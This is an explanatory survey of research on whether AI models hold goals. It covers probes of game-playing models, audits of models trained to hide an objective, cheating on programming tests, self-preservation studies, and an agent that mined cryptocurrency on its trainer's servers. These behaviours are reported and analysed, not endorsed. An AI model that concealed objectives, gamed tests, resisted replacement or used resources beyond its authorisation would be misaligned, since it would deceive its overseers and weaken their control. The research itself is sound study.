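A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a network's activations. A non-linear probe is itself a small neural network, so it can find information stored in more complicated forms, but it may also compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. Researchers therefore fit the same probe to a network with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, the original network's training added little to the probe's result.

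A successful probe shows only that information is present in the model. Researchers need other tests to show that the model uses that information or that the information works as a goal.

| Finding | Test | Example in the purchasing model |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads it from the activations much better than from a random network's | A probe can tell how much of the budget is left |
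| The model uses it | Editing the activations changes the output in the expected way | Raising the internal figure for the remaining budget makes the orders larger |
| It works as a goal | Editing it redirects many kinds of action towards a different outcome | On the same screens, the model stops spending the budget and starts saving it, whether it is buying parts, licences or repairs |

A model might represent the amount left in the budget only because the screen displays it. Even a model that uses this amount might only have a habit of ordering more when a lot of money is left. A goal should also affect the choice of means, so a model with the goal of using up the budget should find something else to buy if the usual supplier closes.

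### Board positions in Othello

The clearest results come from small models that learned only to predict moves in a game. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 20 million transcripts that listed only the squares where players had placed discs, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A computer had generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so neither player was trying to win.

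The move that the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games could not explain this accuracy. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained a new model. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the new model's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

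Li and colleagues then fitted probes to read the contents of each square. Their best non-linear probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when fitted to a random network. The error rate of their linear probes never fell below 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had used the wrong categories. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the colours of those two roles swap every turn. A linear probe was right 99.6% of the time when the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", but at most 75% of the time when they were black, white and empty.

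So a probe can fail because the researchers' concepts don't match the model's. If a probe for "wants to protect the budget" failed on the purchasing model, the model might still represent something close to it, such as money that the department is about to lose.

To find out whether the model used the board information, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe reported a change to one square. They then compared the moves the model predicted with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per case on average, compared with 2.68 if they left the activations alone. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler edit:

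x′ = x + α × d

Here d is the direction in the activations that the probe associates with, say, "mine", and α sets the size of the change. This change reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, a 2025 follow-up, tested seven kinds of language model, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and reports further evidence that training on move sequences produces a representation of the board.

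The board representation only partly explains the model's moves. Nanda and colleagues expected the model to work out the board before the legal moves, but from about the middle of the game it often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that when few squares are empty, the model may also use a simpler method that doesn't need the whole board. Editing the board representation still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use several methods at once. Similarly, the purchasing model might spend more in December because of both the budget and the date, and an engineer who found one cause could easily miss the other.

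A representation of the board resembles a belief about the game more than a goal. Li and colleagues came closer to the question of goals when they trained another model on about 140,000 human games, mostly from championships, and compared which squares affected each model's predictions. For the model trained on random games, the important squares were nearly always those that made the predicted move legal. For the model trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it were predicting good moves and not just legal ones. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player could guess the first model's goal from a map of these squares. But a model could also depend on many squares because it has learned patterns from expert play, without representing winning as an outcome.

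### Player skill in chess

Chess is a better test of the claim that imitators infer what their demonstrators are like. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models only to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games that people had played online. In a sample of 100 games that a model played, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time.

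A linear probe read the contents of a square from the larger model with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a random network. Karvonen then erased a piece from the model's internal board without changing the game record. Before the edit, only about 41% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because the model often moved that piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. The edit also blurred the positions of some other pieces.

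Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network. To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen took the model's average activations in games between strong players and subtracted its average activations in games between weak ones. He could then add the result, called a skill vector, to the model's activations or subtract it from them while the model played the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level.

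| Start of the game | Win rate, no edit | Win rate, skill vector added | Win rate, skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves, the model predicts the rest of the game as though the players were weak. The mixture-of-goals account implies the same. Unfamiliar positions probably explain some of the drop in the win rate, but they less easily explain why the skill vector reversed much of it. The result is good evidence that a model trained only to predict people can estimate a hidden trait of those people and use the estimate to choose its own moves.

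Skill is different from a goal. Nearly everyone in the data was presumably trying to win, so the model had little reason to represent that aim separately from how people play chess. Researchers also can't fit a probe for the aim without examples of players who had a different one. Games by people who were trying to lose would help, because losing on purpose to a weak opponent takes skill. If an edit made the model switch from predicting a strong player's attempts to win to predicting that player's attempts to lose, without changing its estimate of the player's skill, that would be much closer to finding a goal.

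Researchers have also looked for planning in chess networks. Jenner and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that a policy network, which outputs moves directly, had learned to look ahead, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) recounts. The 2025 study extended the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves. Look-ahead is relevant to whether a model is a learned optimiser, because Hubinger and colleagues define one by its internal search. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network. So even if a model contains something like a search, that search may not determine a particular move.

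These planning studies are evidence about what a chess network can compute. They don't establish that copying human moves is enough to produce look-ahead, because an imitator could predict many moves from patterns alone.

### A language model finding its way through a grid

Arghal and colleagues used behavioural tests and probes to study a language model agent, GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a text drawing of a grid, with A for its own position, G for the goal and # for a wall. They prompted it to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one step at a time. Because the main goal came from the prompt, the experiments could show how the model represents and pursues a goal it is given, but not whether it has learned one of its own.

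Arghal and colleagues first checked whether the agent depended on accidental features of the grids. They reflected each grid, rotated it, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, so an agent heading for the goal should do equally well on the original and changed grids. An agent with a habit of moving right, like the one in CoinRun, should do much worse when the goal is on the left. Across 300 pairs of grids for each change, they found no statistically significant difference in the agent's success rate or its share of optimal moves.

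The next grids contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In grids with a key but no door, it sometimes went for the useless key, but still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. In a third kind of grid, with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs there, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key.

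The agent's attraction to keys could come from the prompt rather than from habits or values it learned in training. The prompt described how keys and doors work and included the instruction "You must pick up the key before you can open the door." This was irrelevant in a grid with no door, but a model that applied the instruction carelessly would fetch the key anyway. The finding that 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves went towards the useless key is also based on very few moves, because an average of 97.2% of its moves in the grids with no door were optimal.

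An objective of collecting keys seems the least likely explanation, because an agent with one would presumably not leave the key behind in 83% of runs. Researchers could test this by removing the instructions about keys, then by telling the agent that the key opens nothing. If the agent still went for the key, they could block the direct route to it. An agent that took a long detour to get the key, and did worse at the task in its prompt as a result, would be acting much more as though it valued keys.

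### Reading the agent's map and its plan

Arghal and colleagues next tried to reconstruct the agent's internal map of the grid from its activations. They trained a probe to take the activations and the coordinates of one square, and classify that square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The non-linear probe tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal, but even on the largest grids, its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position. It located walls less reliably.

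Some of the agent's mistakes could be sensible moves given a blurred map, such as one that misplaces the goal by one square. The researchers compared the agent's moves with the best moves on each decoded map and found that, on average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

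This is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the effect. The agent has only four possible moves, and often two of them lead towards a given square, so an arbitrary wrong map would also make some mistakes look sensible. At every grid size, the true grid explained the agent's moves at least as well as the decoded map did, which suggests the probe's map was often less accurate than the agent's own information.

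Another probe was designed to read the agent's plan. It took the activations from three positions in the text and output up to ten moves at once. If it had output the moves one at a time, it could have predicted later moves from earlier ones and might have produced a plan that wasn't in the model.

| Moves the probe had to get right | Before the agent reasons | After the agent reasons | Random guessing |
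|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The activations therefore contain some information about later moves, though random guessing is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. Reasoning made the longer plan harder to decode from the activations, although it made the next move easier. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model moves from representing the whole grid to choosing its next step. If so, a probe for a long-term goal might succeed or fail depending on when researchers apply it.

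The most important experiment tested whether the agent used this information. The researchers prepared pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They ran the model on one grid and replaced some of its activations with those from the other, a method called activation patching. Replacing the activations at a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer did change it, but only at the positions in the text that described the grid and the one just before the answer.

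Replacing every layer's activations for the grid description is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the goal is stored. Replacing them at a single layer may have failed because the model stores the goal in many places and the unchanged copies outweigh the edited one, or because the probe reads information the model no longer needs. In the terms of the table above, Arghal and colleagues found that the goal's position was present but could not isolate a representation that the agent used. This is a practical version of Rajcic and Søgaard's doubt that a goal must have a particular form inside a system.

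### An audit with a known answer

When researchers find an internal state that seems to represent a model's objective, they usually can't check whether they are right. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other people to find it. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether investigators can tell what a model has learned to pursue from what it appears to pursue.

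The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training in place of human judges. Reward models have flaws; one might, for example, give high scores to long answers even when they are worse. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing a set of such flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them and not to admit doing so. The finished model also exploited flaws from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit. This is better evidence of an objective than trained habits alone would be, because the single aim of getting high scores from reward models explains behaviour that the training did not directly produce.

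Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it and read its answers. The successful teams searched the training data, found prompts that got around the model's training to conceal its objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret more easily.

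One of the prompting methods is especially relevant to models that imitate. Investigators ask the model to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model learned to hide its objective when writing as the assistant. If hiding it is part of the assistant's character, the model may reveal related information when it writes as someone else.

Access to the training data may have made the task unusually easy, because it included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. The purchasing log, by contrast, contains no statement that the buyers want to protect their budgets. With only four teams, we also can't tell how much of the fourth team's failure was due to its limited access rather than to chance or the methods it tried.

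### Later audits and their success rates

Human audits are hard to repeat, since people who know the answer can't search for it again. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same task to an AI investigator that could talk to the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it settled on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

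*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a more successful audit at Anthropic. A person working with an automated agent correctly identified three models that the company had trained to sabotage it, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

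Sheshadri and colleagues tested a much larger set. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as a bias towards Russian interests or a habit of flattering users, in each of 56 versions of a Llama model. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

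| Investigator's tools or type of model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only, all models | 35.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Best tool, models trained on documents, weaker concealment training | 86.6% |
| Average across tools, models trained on demonstrations, stronger concealment training | 22.2% |

The best tool used another AI system to write the openings of many varied texts, which the model then continued. It did not look inside the model. Tools that examined or altered activations helped somewhat with the models trained on documents when the concealment training was weaker, but on average they did slightly worse than ordinary conversation against the stronger concealment training.

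A tool could also find the right evidence without leading the investigator to the right conclusion. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in one of these models, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Another tool altered activations to make models more honest, and some of them then falsely confessed to faults. This tool reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

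The models that learned from demonstrations are more like the purchasing model than those that learned from documents, because their training data contained examples of the behaviour rather than descriptions of it. They were also harder to audit, and with the stronger concealment training, no auditing tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

### Objectives that nobody planted

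Even these success rates may be too high to expect for objectives that arise without anyone intending them. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they planted their behaviours through narrow extra training, which tends to change a small part of the model in a way that researchers can interpret. An objective that developed gradually over all of training might be spread more widely through the model. Investigators would also have no known answer to check their findings against, so they couldn't tell a true discovery from a convincing mistake.

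Researchers can look instead for unplanned behaviours that someone has already confirmed in another way. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, do this by measuring how easily a model learns a behaviour that an investigator suspects. They train the model on obvious examples of it, but allow the training to change only a small share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model that has to learn it from scratch. Their score compares the two kinds of training:

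score = behaviour after changing a fraction of the parameters / behaviour after changing all of them

They first tested the method on five pairs of models. One model in each pair behaved badly only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, and the other never behaved badly. The two could not be distinguished using ten standard prompting attacks, but they could be after limited training. For four of the five bad behaviours, the difference was usually clearest when the training changed 3–10% of the parameters. For the fifth, leaving tasks unfinished, the training had to change a larger share.

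They then applied the method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. A large automated search had already found prompts that triggered this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When training could change 5% of the parameters, the score was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. Nobody had planted the tendency to make false claims, so this is some evidence that auditing methods can work on tendencies that arise on their own. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

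The firm could apply the method by briefly training its purchasing model on examples of buyers using up a budget in months other than December. If the model learned this pattern much faster than an unrelated one, it probably already had the tendency. But the firm would first have to suspect that the budget was influencing the orders. The model could also learn quickly if it had stored a habit of placing large orders and only needed to apply it more often, so the engineers would still have to check whether it stopped placing large orders when buyers no longer lost unspent money.

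## Deployed assistants: what imitation gave and what later training added

Suppose the firm replaces its purchasing model with a commercial assistant, a post-trained language model that can place orders. When the firm later plans to switch to a cheaper product, the assistant starts adding notes to its reports about the risks of switching. It may do this because it learned from human text that people defend their jobs. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded it for finishing long tasks, which a replacement would interrupt. The firm may have instructed it to warn about any threat to supply. Or the software may save the assistant's notes and show them to it each morning, so that one chance warning leads to many.

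All four explanations predict the same notes, so the firm won't find the cause by reading more notes. It has to change one possible cause while keeping the others fixed.

| Possible source | What to change | Who can usually do this |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Remove or rewrite the instructions | The firm |
| The surrounding software | Delete the saved notes, or change how the software samples answers | The firm |
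| Post-training | Give the same test to the base model | The developer, or anyone if the base model is public |
| Human text | Train a new model on different text | The developer, at great expense |

If the warnings continue after the first two changes, the firm knows that training caused them, but not which kind of training. Most reports about deployed assistants establish no more than this.

### The persona selection model

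*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an account of how the two kinds of training fit together. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude assistants, build on the simulator view and say that the general idea is not their own.

Their account starts with pretraining, the imitation training that produces a base model. Much of the training text is about people who want things, so the model learns to write as many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. In one story that a base model completed, a man gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same promotion.

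A developer can already turn this model into a rough assistant by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and someone called "Assistant". In 2021, Askell and colleagues did this by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The model is still only predicting what the Assistant in such a document would say next.

Post-training then adjusts the model so that the Assistant's replies fit the developer's preferences. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly refines the model's picture of who the Assistant is. They recommend predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond as the example does, since training will make the Assistant more like that character.

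In the strictest version of this idea, training examples work exactly like evidence in the mixture-of-goals formula. The purchasing model began with odds of about 2.3 to one that a buyer was a cost-cutter. Each cheap order multiplies those odds by 4.5, so training on five of them would raise the odds to about 4,300 to one. Deleting the order history would not undo this training, so every new session would start at those higher odds. Four expensive orders in a row would still bring the odds back to about even. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, though they find the looser account useful for predicting what assistants do.

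### How good the evidence is

Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many sentences stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, with no examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. This makes sense if training teaches the model facts about a character, and is harder to explain if training only strengthens habits. This account can also explain emergent misalignment, in the same way as the mixture-of-goals account.

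Other evidence comes from assistants that describe themselves as human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why people crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to reward such claims, so the claims probably come from human text. They are evidence that imitation still affects what a finished assistant says, but not that imitation gives it goals.

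In an experiment that bears more directly on goals, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this particular goal, and they are surely right. But the researchers had already written that there was a secret goal, and the model then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. So the experiment shows that a model can draw on the text it learned to imitate when its character needs a goal, though it is much weaker evidence that the model was pursuing one.

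Studies of model internals also suggest that post-training reuses what pretraining built. Features that researchers find in a base model mostly still work in the assistant made from it, and in one study fewer than 1% of features were specific to the assistant. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the Assistant, the models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. Marks and colleagues caution that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would tend to miss features that post-training built from scratch.

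### Whether anything outside the character has goals

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the account is complete. If it were, someone who fully understood the Assistant's character would never be surprised by what the assistant did. They leave open whether some agency lies outside the Assistant. Agency here means roughly having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. They describe a range of views, and the warnings about switching products show how three of them differ.

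On the "operating system" view, the model has no aims and only works out what its characters would do. The warnings then come from the Assistant, which the model portrays as someone who would rather not be replaced. On the opposite view, the model has goals of its own, perhaps alien ones, and plays the Assistant because doing so serves those goals. People online call this hidden agent a shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction. It might stop playing the Assistant in a situation very unlike its training.

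The router view lies between the two. Suppose the developer rewarded the model for keeping customers. The model might have learned to switch between characters until it found one the customer responded to, such as an anxious adviser who dwells on risks. The switching would help keep the customer, even though none of the characters would want to do so.

Marks and colleagues give an example of how this could work with deception. A model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers then train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, who would be telling the truth. A probe for lying characters would detect one in the first case but not the second, although the user gets the same false impression from both.

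They offer two reasons to think that the Assistant accounts for most of an assistant's agency. The first is that post-training may teach a model little that is new. The evidence is mixed. One study found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The second reason is that training tends to adapt whatever already works, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. A model that can already portray thousands of purposeful people can easily use that ability to produce purposeful behaviour.

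Some direct evidence also counts against a strong form of the hidden-agent view. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as a fragment of a computer file and continued the file. A base model might well have done the same. Outside conversations, assistants usually show no more sign of lasting goals than base models do. This is reassuring about the cases people have tried, but it doesn't rule out a hidden agent that acts only in very unusual situations.

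### What reinforcement learning might build

Reinforcement learning can produce skilled, purposeful play without any imitation. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, networks that began with random weights became superhuman at chess and Go without seeing any human games. Any aims those networks have did not come from people. A language model does start from human text, but on the rival view, enough reinforcement learning will move it away from the characters it began with and towards goals that the rewards favoured. LawZero's account of implicit agency allows for goals that arise this way as well as goals inherited from human text.

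Marks and colleagues agree that much more post-training would give such goals more opportunity to form. They say their account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only their impression.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured how far post-training moves a model away from prediction. They compared base versions of two language models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. On nine collections of text, the RLHF versions predicted the next word less well, even when the text was conversations with assistants. The researchers then trained both versions further on each collection, and the RLHF versions generally remained worse at prediction.

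The RLHF versions were better at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten tokens for a prompt appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers, often as part of a longer sequence of stock phrases in a fixed order. They call these phrases anchor spans and compare them to an outline that the model fills in differently each time.

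They argue that this trade-off may be unavoidable. An agent can only carry out a long plan if it can rely on its own later actions, while a good predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty about what people will do next. If every token carries a 0.1% chance of derailing an answer, an answer of 1,000 tokens will stay on track only 37% of the time. Cutting the risk to 0.01% per token raises this to 90%. The same trade-off applies to the purchasing model on the screen where buyers ordered 100 units seven times in ten. A model that gives this order a probability of 0.99 predicts the buyers less accurately, but it can plan deliveries around its own next order.

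This result doesn't require the model to have acquired a goal. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one character will also give more uniform answers than one that spreads it across many, as the persona selection model predicts. The retraining result is harder to explain this way, because if RLHF had only selected a character, further training on ordinary text should have undone the selection fairly easily. RLHF therefore probably changed something more than the choice of character in these models, though a loss of predictive skill isn't the same as a new aim. These models are also old, and their post-training was much simpler than that of current agents.

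### The same questions before and after post-training

Few studies ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. The experiment by Tice and colleagues includes the comparison that comes closest to isolating imitation. Each of their questions has a misaligned option that would help with many different goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

Before post-training, the model that was also trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 36 percentage points less often than the model trained only on ordinary web text. After post-training, and with a new prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap was still 25 points. Post-training and the new prompt together lowered the rate by only 11 points in the model trained only on ordinary text, and we can't tell how much of that was due to the prompt. In this experiment, the text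 the models were trained to imitate affected the rate more than post-training and the new prompt did.

The balance could easily be different in other models. The post-training consisted of about 2.15 million sample conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Its safety examples came mostly from collections about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and had little to do with an AI that seeks power or avoids shutdown. It also included no reinforcement learning on tasks, which is where an agent would learn to overcome obstacles. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their post-training was simple and say there has been too little research on how goals form in language models.

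In a larger model, post-training created a preference that the base model did not show. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers the Assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. In one version, heads means working out a dice probability, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes doing according to Anthropic's earlier tests. Tails means helping someone poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

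The researchers repeated this with 50 messages, pairing each of five tasks the model liked with each of five it disliked and swapping which side of the coin led to which task. The post-trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the side that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%, as a good predictor of coin tosses should.

This result is surprising because the user is speaking in this text. If a preference belonged only to the Assistant, it should not affect what the model writes for someone else. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences. It may have learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Or the Assistant's traits may affect how the model writes other characters, in which case the preference still belongs to a character.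 The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against the view that a post-trained model is purely a predictor.

It is weaker evidence about any preferences the base model may have. The researchers chose the tasks from a list of the finished assistant's likes and dislikes, and there was no particular reason to expect the base model to share them. A fair search for inherited preferences would also test whether the base model's predictions lean towards outcomes that people in general favour.

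### Self-preservation

LawZero gives the example of self-preservation as a goal that models may absorb from human text, though later training could also produce it. The available studies provide stronger evidence that later training affects self-preservation than that models learned it by imitation.

Perez and colleagues (2023) questioned models about shutdown and found that those with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding it, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). Post-training moved Tice and colleagues' model in the opposite direction, so its effect seems to depend on what it rewards. The 2026 paper, which studies models that choose between "KEEP" and "STOP", also warns that a preference for "KEEP" doesn't demonstrate a motive or intention to survive.

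In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave each model the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether to replace the older one with the newer, which was slightly better on average. Each model answered twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. The researchers counted it as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one, but installing the new system when it played the new one. They didn't ask models directly whether they want to survive, because post-training often teaches them to deny it.

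They tested 23 models, all post-trained, on 1,000 scenarios. A model that tossed a coin each time would score 25%.

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct version | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, Thinking version | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 41.6% |
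| Qwen3-8B, reasoning turned off | 85.6% |

The two versions of Qwen3-30B share a base model, so pretraining can't explain the 43-point difference between them. Much of it could come from whether they reason before answering, rather than from their different post-training, because turning off reasoning in Qwen3-8B made an equally large difference without any retraining. Of the firm's four possible sources, this would be the software rather than the training.

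"Self-preservation" may also be the wrong name for what the test measures. The model doesn't face replacement in either role. The prompt assigns it an identity, and it changes sides when that identity changes. As the old system, a typical model raises the cost of switching as a concern, and as the new one, it dismisses the same cost. This fits the idea that the model argues for whichever character it is playing, and human text contains plenty of such arguments. Without results from base models, though, we can't tell whether imitation is enough to produce this behavior.

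Later training can also put self-preservation into a model directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on short exchanges in which an assistant argues against its own shutdown or replacement by pointing to what would be lost, such as unfinished work, then tested them in 36 new scenarios of up to eight turns. In one scenario, the user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that it stay available during the changeover. An AI judge rated this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though the model neither refused the request nor deceived the user.

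This kind of fine-tuning is also imitation training, on examples that someone has chosen. Many assistants learn by imitation again in post-training, often from text that other AI systems wrote, so the firm can't simply divide an assistant's behaviour into an imitated part from pretraining and a rewarded part from later training.

In a study that let models act instead of answering questions, Schlatter and colleagues (2025) reported that agents sometimes resisted a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda objected, as Migliarini and colleagues recount, that conflicting instructions might explain the resistance. An agent told to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown can't always do both. If clearer instructions removed the resistance, the prompt would explain it better than a wish to survive would.

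### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

An incident at the Chinese technology company Alibaba shows that attribution can be hard even for people who have every log. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an Alibaba team built ROME, an agent that writes software and does other computer tasks. Early one morning during training, the company's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the violations kept recurring, the team compared their times with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the violations.

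Among other unauthorised activity, the agent had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by performing computations. This took computing capacity away from training and raised the cost of training. The agent had not been told to mine and did not need to for any of its tasks. The team describes such actions as "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning.

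The phrase could mean that the agent had the instrumental goal of gaining money, or that mining was a side effect, something it did while trying things out. The team does not report that the agent spent the proceeds or planned to. If it had no use for the money, the second reading is correct.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), written for the AI forecasting project AI 2027, gives six candidates for the goals a hypothetical future agent would have after training. Daniel Kokotajlo did not have ROME in mind, but each candidate suggests an explanation of the mining.

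| Candidate goal | How it might explain the mining | What the Alibaba team reports |
|---|---|---|
| The written specification | The agent followed its instructions | No task asked for mining |
| What the developers intended | The developers wanted it | They treated it as a security incident |
| A distorted version of either | The agent took an instruction to use its resources well too broadly | Mining did not help with the tasks |
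| Reward | Episodes with mining scored higher | No scores for these episodes |
| A proxy for reward, or a generally useful goal | The agent had learned to gather resources whatever the task | Mining gathers a resource, but there is no sign of what it was for |
| Something else, such as a role absorbed from text | The agent did what some people do with other people's servers, or what rogue AI does in stories | No comparison with earlier versions of the agent |

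The first two explanations fail, the third has little support, and the other three remain possible. Three forecasters estimated how likely each candidate goal was to be prominent in the hypothetical agent. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 50% for reward, 50% to 80% for proxies and generally useful goals, and 50% to 90% for "something else". The estimates can total more than 100% because an agent may have several goals. People who had thought hard about the question therefore disagreed widely even before there was an incident to explain.

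Kokotajlo also allows for mixtures, including agents that pursue one goal in some circumstances and another otherwise. An agent could work on its programming task in most episodes and gather resources only when it found idle processors. That condition would fit the intermittent violations, but so would many others, and the team's account doesn't identify the right one.

The list includes only goals, but the agent could also have acted out of habit. An agent in reinforcement learning tries an enormous number of actions, some of them very unlikely. If it did something strange once in 100,000 episodes, it would do so about ten times in a million, and a firewall would flag every case. The agent could have learned the whole sequence of steps for running a mining program from text, as a habit that a certain kind of prompt or screen sets off. Its behaviour would still look purposeful, because the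 steps fit together coherently.

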